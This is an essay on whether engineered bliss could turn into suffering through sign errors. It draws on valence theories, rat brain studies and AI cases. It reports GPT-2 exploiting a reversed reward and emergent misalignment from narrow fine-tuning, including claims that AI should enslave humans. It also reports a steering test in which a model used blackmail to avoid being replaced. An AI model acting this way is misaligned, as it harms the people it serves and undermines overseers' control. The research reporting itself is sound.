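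Berg adds that an agent that expects a heavy penalty and then receives it still feels bad, despite having almost no prediction error, because the penalty thwarts one of its goals. This is sensible, since a toothache doesn't stop hurting when it becomes predictable, but it brings the zero point back. The formula gives a fully expected penalty an error of zero, so if the agent still feels bad, the sign must come from the goal. A theorist then has to say where the line falls between meeting the goal and thwarting it. An agent that always gets −1 because that is the best lever available might be on either side of that line.

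Berg's discussion of AI training runs into the same difficulty. Training a neural network usually means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Since every adjustment starts from an error, Berg concludes that if the thesis is right, the experience of training is mostly negative. But Joffily and Coricelli, whom Berg cites as holding a related view, identify valence with how fast free energy falls. Free energy is roughly a measure of how badly a system's predictions fit its input. On their view, shrinking error feels good, and error mostly shrinks during successful training.

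So two closely related theories seem to give opposite signs to the same process. A programmer can also maximise the negative of the loss instead of minimising the loss, and every adjustment to the network will be the same. This change seems very unlikely to affect how training feels. A builder who used Berg's theory to choose which kinds of learning to copy across a galaxy might discard the pleasant ones.

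Prediction-error theories have one advantage for a builder worried about sign errors. Berg predicts that inverting the sign of a system's evaluations would also invert its learning and its reports, so its performance would get worse. People could notice that, which they could not do with the shifted rewards. This protection lasts only while the units have a task to do well and someone is checking.

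### Symmetry and the trouble with near-harmony

Michael Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016) proposes a theory of pleasure that leaves out goals and learning. It assumes, following integrated information theory, that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object with exactly the same structure. If some experiences really do feel better than others, some property of that object must correspond to how good they feel. Johnson thinks this property should be simple, and that it should belong to the object as a whole because pleasantness seems to pervade an entire experience. He proposes symmetry as that property.

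A symmetry is a change that leaves something looking the same. A square has eight: four rotations, counting the one that leaves it unmoved, and four reflections. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which grew out of Johnson's book, summarizes the theory on its wiki. According to that summary, *PrincipiaQualia*, symmetry feels good, like a major chord; antisymmetry feels bad, like nails on a chalkboard; and asymmetry feels neutral, like white noise.

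Much of Johnson's evidence is about music, which he finds more pleasurable than its survival value would explain. Infants of two and four months already seem to prefer consonant sounds, and playing two favourite songs at once is unpleasant. Under this theory, hedonium would be a structure whose activity is as regular as possible, perhaps a lattice humming in perfect harmony. A builder of such lattices would rely heavily on Johnson's assumption that regular activity in a network roughly implies symmetry in the corresponding experience.

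In *Tonal Consonance and Critical Bandwidth* (1965), Reinier Plomp and Willem Levelt reported how people rate pairs of pure tones. Two identical tones sound smooth, but the pair quickly becomes rough as the tones move apart in pitch. The roughness peaks when the gap is about a quarter of the critical band, the range within which the ear can't fully separate two tones, and fades as the gap approaches the full width of the band.

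Near 500 hertz the critical band is roughly 100 hertz wide, so the most unpleasant tone to play with a 500-hertz tone is at about 525 hertz. A tone 5 percent off is much more unpleasant than one 20 percent off. A tone at 501 hertz produces only a slow wobble, so very small errors are nearly harmless.

Listeners accept noise and love harmony but recoil from some sounds in between. Mermikides (2024), in the Gresham College lecture *Musical Consonance & Dissonance*, compares this reaction to the uncanny valley, the revulsion people feel at dummies and waxworks that look almost human. One of his examples has harmonics much like a trumpet's, except that they rise slightly too high.

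If valence worked like roughness, a builder who steadily cut a design's tuning error from 20 percent to 5 percent would make it worse the whole way, and could end up with one of the worst designs possible. Bliss would come only when the error fell well below 1 percent. Units that started out perfect could also drift out of tune with wear, into the range of error where the experience is worst.

The curve may not apply literally to a lattice, because the critical band is a property of the inner ear. Johnson does, however, predict a similar effect in the brain. He suggests stimulating the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with weak magnetic pulses at frequencies in simple proportion, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 hertz. He expects this to feel much better than the same treatment at 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02 hertz, all within about 1 percent of the original frequencies. He said the experiment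 was well beyond his budget.

Even someone who accepts the theory can't yet say how a near miss would feel, because the two ways of applying it give different answers. In a later paper, Johnson treats the number of an object's symmetries, the size of its symmetry group, as the best measure. Nudging one corner of a square in an arbitrary direction cuts that number from eight to one. QRI quotes him as saying that a single point out of position is enough to break a symmetry. By this measure, a slightly damaged lattice has almost no symmetry left, and asymmetry is supposed to feel neutral, like white noise. The comparison with music suggests that the same lattice would feel like nails on a chalkboard.

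Counting simple ratios does not help either. A perfect fifth is a ratio of 3 to 2, but 3,001 to 2,000 is almost the same interval and a far more complicated fraction. A measure that jumps between the two would rate every physical structure as dissonant, since no real oscillator keeps an exact ratio. Researchers have therefore proposed smoother measures of consonance, and the choice among them would determine how much error a builder could tolerate.

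QRI's *Quantifying Bliss* proposes estimating valence from the amounts of consonance, dissonance and noise in a system. This method at least distinguishes a mistuned pattern from a random one. A builder who reduced the noise without checking the dissonance might turn a neutral lattice into a painful one.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris doubts the whole approach because he thinks human brains probably encode valence through many complicated, interconnected mechanisms that would not look simple on a brain scan. Even if symmetry did track pleasure in people, that would look to him like an accident of human brains, and he would be very surprised if every possible conscious system that learns and pursues goals had to work that way. Johnson had put the theory's chance of being true at roughly 80 percent, and Shlegeris offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that it would not lead to a new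 science of emotional well-being. Johnson replied that he held the figure loosely, that Shlegeris had not engaged with the details, and that no rival theory was clear enough to test.

For a builder, the more serious worry is whether the theory holds for other kinds of mind. Even if an experiment on human volunteers showed that harmonious brain activity feels good, it would not show whether a humming crystal feels anything like it. *a review of principia qualia* similarly argues that testing the correlation alone tells people little without a broader theory of consciousness. Symmetry might also be a by-product of something else that feels good, such as concentration. A reader of Johnson's extract suggested that consonance often triggers pleasure but is not itself pleasure, in which case a lattice would contain the trigger but nothing for it to act on.

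Defenders of the theory accept that it conflicts with the rival designs. *People are asking for object-level justifications for the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, a forum post, predicts that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres would not feel good if something prevented the large-scale harmony that usually follows, and that inducing the harmony directly would feel good even if the pleasure centres were inhibited. It predicts similar results for prediction errors. If so, someone could build the ideal reward machine or the ideal surprise machine and produce no pleasure.

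### When the rest of the mind decides the sign

Many philosophers think that whether a state is pleasant depends on what the rest of the mind does with it. On that view, a builder who copies only the "pleasure signal" from a brain has copied something that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or something that could become unpleasant.

Carruthers defends evaluativism, the view that valence is a representation of value. A positive signal represents something as good for the creature, as a fuel gauge represents a tank as full, and a negative signal represents something as bad. The signal has this meaning because it reliably carries information about what helps or harms the creature, and because the mind uses that information to choose between options, learn what things are worth, and direct attention. On this view, hedonium would be the smallest system that represents its situation as extremely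 good and uses that representation in something like these ways.

Suppose a builder records the firing of a person's orbitofrontal cortex at a moment of joy and plays it back in a chip. Nothing in the chip chooses, learns or attends. The signal no longer carries information about anything, so it probably doesn't represent anything as good. The builder might then add machinery to make the chip more lifelike. If that machinery learned to avoid whatever came with the signal, the signal would come to stand for something bad, even though it was still a perfect copy of the firing recorded during joy.

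Proxies that seem obvious can also mislead builders. A builder who thinks pleasure is absorbing might look for signals that seize and hold a mind's attention. Strongly good and strongly bad things both do this, so the builder could end up copying horror. Carruthers gives the example of a gruesome accident, which people can't stop looking at because it is horrible. Whether an event feels good or bad can also depend on a belief. Jumping out of an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the person believes that the parachute works. Someone who copied the racing heart and the rush of the fall but left out the belief would not know whether the unit was terrified or exhilarated.

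Imperativists, including Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, think that valence is closer to an instruction. A pleasant experience contains the message "more of me!" and an unpleasant one contains "less of me!" The best structure would then be an experience that contains the strongest possible instruction to continue. But a signal presumably means "more" rather than "less" because the creature tends to prolong the experience, and a unit in an endless loop can do nothing to prolong or shorten anything. If the instruction in such a unit happened to be "less of me!", the experience would continue for as long as the power lasted, and nobody could tell from outside.

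Carruthers thinks imperativism adds nothing that representations of value don't already explain. He argues that it predicts valence signals in brain areas that plan actions, where researchers mostly don't find them, and predicts that people would look away from the accident. His objections seem strong, though the two views create much the same problems for a builder. He also holds that valence can be unconscious, so a unit might correctly represent its situation as wonderful without feeling anything.

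The most precise of these views makes the sign depend on desire. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if its subject desires, at that moment and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. Each condition rules out a case where someone has a desire but gets no pleasure from the sensation. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, but only because it shows that the alcohol is working. Someone may long for the taste of a childhood cereal and find it horribly sweet when it arrives, so the desire came before the sensation, not during it. Someone may wish to smell roses without noticing that they already are, so the desire isn't about the sensation they are having.

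On this theory, whether a sensation is pleasant depends on the mind's attitude toward it and hardly at all on the sensation itself. Heathwood loves the burn of a vindaloo, while his mother finds spicy food literally painful. A builder could copy the sensations of his dinner perfectly, install them in minds with his mother's attitudes, and fill a galaxy with pain. Minds with no attitudes would feel the burn as neutral. Hedonium would need minds that strongly want their present sensation, whatever it is, and keep wanting it. If they lost that desire, as people tire of a cereal, they would stop enjoying the sensation even though it had not changed.

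Heathwood's theory does supply a zero point. A sensation is neutral if its subject neither wants it to be occurring nor wants it not to be. The exit lever offers a similar choice, but in Heathwood's theory the desire must be about the sensation alone. An agent might refuse to leave because it fears what comes next, so its refusal wouldn't show how it feels now.

Laboratory work that separates wanting from liking in the brain is a problem for Heathwood's view. He could reply that by desire he means favouring something, a mental "thumbs up", and not the urge that drives an addict. But a builder has to tell the two apart in a circuit diagram, and one who built the urge by mistake would make units that crave their condition without enjoying it.

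There is also dispute over how much of a mind the builder needs to create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes how the same touch can bring great pleasure or great distress depending on mood, history and who is touching. The philosopher Bennett Helm concludes that a pleasure or pain makes sense only within a larger pattern of concerns, which for bodily pain includes concern for one's own body.

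The entry argues that Helm's view goes too far. A newborn or a kitten can be in pain without the pattern his view requires. The view would also imply that a dying patient who wants only a quick death should find pain pleasant on balance, because it is a sign that death is near, and so would not need morphine. The entry suggests that any functional role pleasure has may be quite small and local, and shared with simpler animals.

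That objection is convincing, and it makes hedonium more feasible, because the builder may not have to copy a whole personality. But the builder must still find out where the smaller circuit that makes a signal pleasant or painful ends, and copy all of it.

The table below compares each theory's preferred design with the others, on the assumption that every design is conscious in some way unless a theory of valence itself implies otherwise. The verdicts are inferences from the theories.

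| Design | Reward theory | Prediction-error theory | Symmetry theory | Evaluativism and imperativism | Desire theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stuck at its maximum | Blissful, if the zero is where the designer thinks it is | Neutral or empty; bad if the reward slips | Depends only on how harmonious the activity is | No sign, unless the rest of the unit uses the reward as good news | Neutral, unless the unit wants what it feels |
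| Endless pleasant surprises, with expectations reset each time | Painful if the rewards are negative but better than expected | Blissful; miserable if the reset value is too high | Bad if the constant jolts create dissonance | Good if the unit takes each surprise as good for it | Pleasant only if the unit wants the feeling for its own sake |
| Perfectly regular lattice | No valence, since it gets no reward | Empty, since it has no goals and learns nothing | Blissful; if slightly mistuned, neutral or among the worst | No sign, since it represents and demands nothing | Neutral, since it wants nothing |
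| Small mind that represents its situation as extremely good | Depends on its reward | Neutral once it expects the situation | Depends only on how harmonious the activity is | Blissful under evaluativism; under imperativism, only if the state also demands more of itself | Good if it also wants the feeling |
| Small mind that wants its present sensation | Painful if all its rewards are negative | Neutral if nothing gets better; bad if things get worse | Depends only on how harmonious the activity is | Possibly neutral or bad, if it wants the sensation without registering it as good | Blissful; painful if the desire turns to aversion |

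## Have pleasure and pain been reversed by small changes in brains or in AI systems?

Nobody has built any of these designs, so the evidence about how easily good turns into bad comes from existing brains and, much more indirectly, from AI systems that write about feelings. The same droplet of drug can make a rat eat a huge meal or panic, depending on the room. In one patient, stimulation through an electrode contact two millimetres from a helpful one caused despair within seconds. But most of these cases reversed something other than pleasure, such as appetite, movement or the tone of a text.

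### One spot in a rat's brain, two reactions

The nucleus accumbens, near the front of the base of the brain, helps to generate desire. In *Emotional environments retune the valence of appetitive versus fearful functions*, Reynolds and Berridge (2008) used a drug, DNQX, to interrupt the glutamate signals that reach it, many of which come from the cortex. The drug acts on about a cubic millimetre of tissue. According to Medical Xpress' *Changing stress levels can make brain flip from 'desire' to 'dread'* (2008), which reprinted the university's announcement, rats that received it at the front of the nucleus accumbens ate more than eight times their normal amount, while those that received it at the back behaved as if they had met a snake or a scorpion.

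At sites in between, the reaction depended on the surroundings. In the rats' quiet home cages, a droplet almost anywhere in the structure produced appetite. In a room with bright lights and loud Iggy Pop music, conditions that rats avoid, the same droplet produced intense fear at most sites.

Richard (2012), in *Mesocorticolimbic Generation of Desire and Dread along a Rostrocaudal Gradient*, tested the same sites in both settings and found that all but one (90 percent) switched between appetite and fear. Rats given the drug spent an average of 879 seconds of a one-hour session eating at home, and 507 seconds in the stressful room. In the stressful room they also did more than six times as much "defensive treading", in which a rat kicks up its bedding as wild rodents kick sand at a snake.

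"Flip" slightly overstates the change, because in most of the rats the stressful room added fear without removing the desire to eat. Rats given a dummy injection in that room ate for only 153 seconds, so the drug was still making the others very hungry. About 60 percent of the rats in that room showed both reactions, usually eating first and panicking later, and two of them alternated more than 25 times in an hour.

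Richard could also remove the dread by mixing in raclopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor (D2). This stopped the treading and the distress calls at sites that otherwise produced fear. It left the appetite intact, and eating in the stressful room rose to 712 seconds. Muscimol, a drug that imitates the inhibitory neurotransmitter GABA, also produces eating at the front and fear at the back, but Richard found that its effects barely changed with the room. So a builder who copied this piece of brain would have to know which incoming signals the sign depends on, and would also have to supply the right surroundings.

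### Wanting without liking

A rat that eats eight times its normal amount clearly wants food, but it may not enjoy the food more. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning, which the brain can produce separately. Researchers estimate "liking" by running a sweet or bitter liquid into a rat's mouth and counting its reactions. Lip licks and tongue protrusions count as liking, while gapes, headshakes and flailing forelimbs count as disliking.

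In *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens*, Faure, Richard and Berridge (2010) used this test with both drugs on the same rats, giving them a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. DNQX, the drug whose effect depends on the room, did not change the rats' reactions at any site. Reynolds and Berridge therefore reversed motivation, and nobody has shown that the rats' pleasure reversed with it.

Muscimol did change the reactions to taste, and its effect depended heavily on small differences in position. In a band about half a millimetre thick near the front, the drug raised the average number of positive reactions from 19.5 to 34.3. In the rear half of the region, it cut them from 20.8 to 2.0 and nearly doubled the negative reactions, from 12.9 to 25.3. Immediately in front of the band, the average number of positive reactions fell from 21.1 to 12.0, though this could have been chance. The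 result for the band comes from a handful of rats, so its exact borders are uncertain.

Researchers call such a band a hedonic hotspot. A coldspot is a place where the same drug reduces liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes one of each in a neighbouring structure. An opioid raised liking for sugar to 173 percent of its normal level in the hotspot and lowered it to 61 percent in the coldspot. Signs of disgust fell to 36 percent in the hotspot but did not change in the coldspot. So a builder who missed this hotspot and hit the coldspot would reduce pleasure without necessarily causing displeasure.

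Wanting and liking can also change in opposite directions. In other experiments with muscimol, rats injected at some middle sites ate more, but they reacted to tastes with more disgust and later avoided the place where they had received the drug. Someone who measured only how much the rats ate would have concluded that the drug felt good to them.

These facial reactions are useful proxies for feeling, since a rat can't tell anyone how it feels. But in 1978, Grill and Norgren showed that rats still make the same faces to sweet and bitter tastes after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem. The reactions can therefore occur without most of the brain regions that many scientists associate with conscious feeling. A shift from licking to gaping is good evidence that the rat now evaluates the taste differently, but weaker evidence that the taste feels different.

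### Damage that turns sugar disgusting

The ventral pallidum receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens, and its rear half contains another hedonic hotspot, where an opioid makes rats like sugar more. Cromwell and Berridge reported in 1993 that destroying cells in this region made rats respond to sugar with active dislike, and later work confirmed it. If the region were a simple "pleasure centre", the damage would have left the rats indifferent to sugar.

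The reversal can occur without permanent damage. *The Neural Bases of Disgust for Cheese* reports that rats show excessive disgust at sweet tastes when muscimol temporarily silences the ventral pallidum. A drug with the opposite action makes them less averse to a taste they have learned to associate with illness. One plausible explanation is that the healthy ventral pallidum suppresses disgust circuits elsewhere in the brain, and silencing it removes that suppression.

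This is the most worrying of the animal results for someone who wants to build bliss with few resources. If Bostrom's pleasure-maximising AI removed a part that suppressed a negative reaction, the remaining mind would have that reaction all the time. A test of the complete design would not reveal the problem, because the suppressing part would still be there.

The label "hotspot" can also mislead. Tanaka and Tanabe found that bitter tastes that disgusted mice also activated cells in the pallidal hotspot (*Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, 2026). Someone who copied the whole area to reproduce pleasure would copy those cells too. In people, researchers have found changes in the ventral pallidum during disgust at cheese, but brain scanners can't reliably separate its front half from its rear half, so nobody knows how closely the human map matches the rat's.

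Healthy brains also switch a taste between pleasant and unpleasant according to what the body needs. Cells in the rat's ventral pallidum normally fire vigorously for sugar and not for very salty water. After researchers gave rats diuretics to make them crave salt, the same cells responded to the salty water much as they had to sugar, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*. The cells' basic wiring had not changed.

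### What patients have reported

In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of psychiatric illness. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in her brain, and current through some of the contacts relieved her Parkinson's symptoms. Current through a contact two millimetres below those made her look sad within seconds. She began to cry and said that she no longer wanted to live. Her depression lifted within about a minute and a half after the doctors switched off the current, and she laughed and joked for the next few minutes.

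Her words, tears and recovery were consistent with one another, so this is the strongest evidence here that moving an intervention slightly can cause severe suffering. It does not quite show a switch from pleasure to pain. The good contact improved her movement but did not produce bliss, so the two contacts probably affected different, neighboring systems. Anyone engineering matter for bliss would face the same danger wherever systems that produce distress are close to the target.

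In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a different kind of failure in a woman with severe chronic pain who could control an electrode in her thalamus. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and at the worst she used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family and wearing a sore into the fingertip that turned the dial. But she described anxiety mixed with the arousal, and she sometimes begged her family to take the device away, then demanded it back. The case belongs with what *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) calls the "pleasure-electrode controversies" over whether people and animals that work for brain stimulation enjoy it.

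Her stimulator was a success if judged only by her behaviour, since she chose it over nearly everything else, as the rats with appetite-inducing droplets chose food. A builder following Heathwood's desire theory could mistake this kind of craving for pleasure, though she may have felt some pleasure as well.

Expectation can make a normally painful stimulus pleasant without surgery. Price and colleagues reported in 1980 that when people expected severe pain but received milder heat instead, they could find it pleasant, even at a temperature people normally report as painful. This fits the prediction-error theories, but it also fits the view that relief is a separate pleasure that competes with the pain.

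### The same chemical in flies

Schwaerzel and colleagues showed in 2003 that fruit flies need dopamine to learn that an odour predicts an electric shock. The flies seemed to use a different chemical, octopamine, to learn that an odour predicts sugar. People often call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical, but a builder who used the amount of dopamine as a measure of pleasure in flies would apparently have had the sign backwards.

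In 2012, researchers found a separate group of dopamine neurons in flies that signals reward. Dopamine therefore takes part in learning from both reward and punishment, and what it signals depends on which cells release it and where. Similarly, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, desire and active fear in mammals, including rats, share mechanisms involving dopamine and the nucleus accumbens, and both draw attention to whatever triggers them.

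Timing can also reverse what an animal learns from a shock. Tanimoto and colleagues (2004) exposed flies to an odour just before or just after a shock. Flies that smelled the odour before the shock learned to avoid it. Those that smelled it just after the shock later approached it, as they would approach the smell of food, presumably because it had come to signal safety. Nobody knows whether a fly feels anything in either case.

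The ancestors of all these animals needed to pursue some things and escape others, so evolution gave them machinery for both, often close together. An engineered mind need not have that layout. If its designer never included anything that could represent a state as bad, a damaged part might produce no feeling instead of a bad one. But the brain is the only thing anyone is confident can produce pleasure, so the most cautious way to avoid building something that feels nothing is to copy the brain closely. A close enough copy would probably include the machinery for fear and disgust.

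### The night GPT-2 optimised for the worst text

The clearest sign error in an AI system happened at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Human labellers chose the best of four possible continuations of each passage. A second model, the reward model, learned from those choices to give any text a score, $r$. The researchers then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning to write text with high scores.

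A language model that chases a score will exploit flaws in it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the result can be nonsense that happens to score well, because the reward model's judgements become unreliable on text unlike anything it has learned from. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the safeguard against this in a test, GPT-2 produced strings of disconnected words such as "instantly easily easily easily!" The safeguard is a penalty for straying from the original model:

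$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model in training loses a lot of reward if it often writes text that the original model would almost never write. Averaged over the output of the model in training, the penalty measures how far that model has drifted from natural language. Engineers call it the KL penalty, after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

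While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula gives $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which pays the model for writing badly rated text and also for drifting away from natural language. That should produce gibberish. But Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They describe this in a few sentences and do not print the faulty code, but the outcome makes sense if the two reversals cancelled in the second term:

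$$R' = -r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The penalty still worked normally, and only the judgement of good and bad was reversed. The best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to $\rho\, e^{r/\beta}$ under the correct formula and $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$ under the faulty one. Both include the original model's probability $\rho$ as a factor, so text that was wildly improbable before training remains improbable.

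An invented example, with $\beta = 1$, shows the effect on four kinds of continuation.

| Continuation | Probability under the original model | Score $r$ | After correct training | With the judgement reversed and the penalty intact | With both terms reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.3 | +2 | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain | 0.699 | 0 | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| Obscene but fluent | 0.001 | −8 | Almost 0% | 80% | 0% |
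| Gibberish | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 100% |

Obscene text rises from one in a thousand continuations to four in five. Gibberish becomes the most common output only when the formula also rewards the model for differing from the original.

This is close to what happened. The researchers had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as "strongly negative" and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model had learned to give such text very low scores, so under the reversed formula it scored highest. GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. In the paper they suggest a mechanism like the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a faulty run.

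The GPT-2 case shows that a system can keep working with a sign error that pushes it towards the worst output its makers had described. Tomasik's example of an AI with a flipped goal has the same structure. The case is not evidence about pain, though. The text was bad for the people who had to read it, but no evidence suggests that GPT-2 felt anything while writing it.

The difference between the last two columns of the table matters to a builder. Suppose a program searches for blissful structures and scores each one for valence, while a separate test rejects any structure too unlike a brain to be conscious. If a bug reverses both the score and the test, the program will probably select inert junk, which is a null outcome. If it reverses only the score, the program will select the most miserable structure that passes the test, and a better test will make that result worse.

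### Small changes inside newer models

Later work has shown that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

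The insecure code alone did not cause this. When users in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become malicious. The researchers suggest that the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code. In follow-up work at OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of training strengthened an internal feature they connected with a "toxic persona". Artificially increasing that feature in a normal model produced similar misbehaviour, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model.

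This reversal was much less complete than the one caused by the GPT-2 bug, since most of the answers on the selected questions were still acceptable. It also concerns whether a model acts well, which is separate from whether anything feels good to it. It is relevant to engineered bliss because the researchers changed one habit and unintentionally changed the model's general character. A builder who adjusted one property of a mind might similarly shift its valence by accident.

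Researchers can also change a model's state directly while it runs, a technique called steering. They collect the model's internal activity while it processes text that displays some trait, subtract its average activity on text that doesn't, and treat the difference as a direction, $v$. Then they add a multiple of it to the model's activity, $h$, as it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. Chen and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as malice and flattery. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic extracted directions for many emotions from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions differed mainly by roughly how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being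 replaced, steering it towards desperation or away from calm made blackmail more common, and steering it towards calm made it rarer.

Steering a model in the opposite direction takes only a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, whereas reversing a rat's response takes a different room or a droplet in a different place. But the opposite push doesn't always produce an equally strong opposite state. Pushing a model away from malice mostly makes it blander, perhaps because malice has no equally vivid opposite. A large enough push in either direction leaves the model unable to write sensibly.

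The Anthropic researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them. A language model learns from human writing, which uses happy and sad words in different situations, so a good predictor of text would need to distinguish them internally whether or not it felt anything. A builder who used such a direction as a proxy for valence would be relying on a measure of how people write about happiness.

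## When a design for bliss fails, how likely is suffering and how much of it?

Small changes can turn appetite into fear in a rat's brain, but a builder also needs to know how likely a failed design for bliss is to fall below the zero point, and how much pain it would then produce per joule. Writers have debated both questions since 2012, relying mostly on general arguments because nobody has data on artificial bliss.

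### Are bad states more common than good ones?

The writer Gwern raised the first issue in the comments under Shulman's 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium. Gwern wrote that far more physical states are deadly to a body than healthy, and asked why anyone would expect pleasant mental states to be as common as painful ones. Stimulating a nerve in the skin is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Gwern also put the point in terms of entropy, roughly a measure of how many arrangements of a system's parts produce the same overall state. A body can be broken in a huge number of ways but can work in only a few. If pain is a high-entropy state and pleasure a low-entropy one, pleasure will always be harder to create and maintain.

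Michael Johnson, who proposed the symmetry theory of valence, similarly guessed that randomly arranged conscious systems would have more low-valence states than high-valence ones, just as it is easier to destroy something valuable than to make it. Animals have nerve endings all over the body that respond to damage and reliably cause pain, but they have no equivalent for pleasure. Pleasure seems to need a few specialised brain regions to act together, which a random disturbance is unlikely to bring about. Johnson's guess seems to conflict with QRI's summary of his own theory, in which irregular patterns feel neutral, because nearly all random arrangements are irregular.

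Shulman replied that Gwern was describing evolved creatures, whose design engineers need not copy. Natural selection tied pain to dysfunction because dysfunction leaves an animal with fewer offspring, and a dysfunctional body happens to be a disorderly one. Selection also gave pain its direct nerves because heat or pressure at one point on the skin is easy to detect and useful to avoid, whereas the things that help an animal are harder to identify. Sugar, for example, is good for a hungry animal but useless to a full one, so a nerve that made sugar pleasant every time would encourage a full animal to keep eating.

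The reply seems right as far as it goes. A circuit that represents its situation as wonderful need not be more orderly than one that represents it as terrible.

Gwern answered that it matters whether the mind is isolated. A mind with goals about the outside world and accurate information about it is satisfied only when the world actually meets those goals, and arranging the world takes as much order as the goals require. Ordinary hedonium avoids this problem because it has no contact with anything outside. But if Armstrong is right that a happy unit must be in real contact with its surroundings, the builder has to supply good surroundings too, and most possible surroundings are bad.

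A failed design will resemble the intended one in most respects, so the risk of suffering depends on which states are close to the intended one as well as on how many of all possible states are bad. In evolved brains, some states close to pleasure are very unpleasant. Rats with damage to the ventral pallidum, for example, were disgusted by sugar. Nobody knows which states are close to that of a blissful lattice or a heavily trimmed program. The proportion of bad states among all possible states matters most if the builder's theory is so wrong that using it to choose a design is no better than choosing at random.

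### What a high score is worth

A builder would score many candidate designs with the best available theory and choose the one with the highest score. This usually gives a better result than a random choice, but it also favours designs whose scores are too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in ordinary decisions. Suppose three projects are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates their values with errors that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount, even though none of the estimates was biased.

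The same reasoning applies to bliss. Let $v$ be a design's true valence, with 0 as the zero point, and let $u$ be its score. The score is $v$ plus a normal error that averages zero and is independent of $v$. Suppose also that true valence follows a normal distribution with an average of $m$ across the class of designs that the builder searches. The expected true valence of a design with score $u$ is then

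$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid u] = m + b\,(u - m), \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

$b$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between designs. If $b$ is 1, the scores are perfect. If $b$ is 0, the scores are noise, and the best guess for every design is the class average. Test designers use the same formula to estimate a pupil's true ability from one mark. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to reward models like the one that scored GPT-2's text. There, optimising against an imperfect reward partly improves the text and partly selects for noise, in proportion to the variances of true quality and noise.

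Suppose, as an invented example, that a typical design in the class is unpleasant, with $m = -10$, and that $b = 0.5$. The formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid u] = -10 + 0.5\,(u + 10) = 0.5u - 5$$

A design that scores 0 has an expected valence of −5, and one that scores 8, which the builder's theory counts as pleasant, has −1. Only designs that score above 10 have a positive expected valence. This break-even score depends heavily on the quality of the measure. It is about 1 when $b$ is 0.9 and 90 when $b$ is 0.1.

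The disagreement between Gwern and Shulman affects how a builder should interpret a modest positive score. If $m$ is 0, meaning that painful designs are no more common or intense than pleasant ones, the builder can trust the score to have the right sign. If Gwern and Johnson are right, the same score could mean that the design probably suffers.

A design with positive expected valence could still suffer. Suppose that true valence and the errors both have a standard deviation of 10, which gives $b = 0.5$. A design's true valence then has a standard deviation of about 7 around its expected value. Half of the designs that score exactly 10 would suffer, as would about 24 percent of those that score 20 and 8 percent of those that score 30. Only about one design in 430 would score 30 or more.

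With errors of this kind, a wider search always helps. The highest-scoring of a million random designs would score about 59 but have an expected valence of about 24. The chance that it would suffer is only about 3 in 10,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on the theory of artificial agents, treats this kind of error as one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people start aiming at it. It suggests that this form looks the easiest to beat, because the chooser can apply the formula and mark down the high scores. But a builder needs to know $m$ and $b$ to do this. Estimating them requires designs whose true valence is already known, and the only examples anyone has are animals and people.

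### When a few designs fool the measure completely

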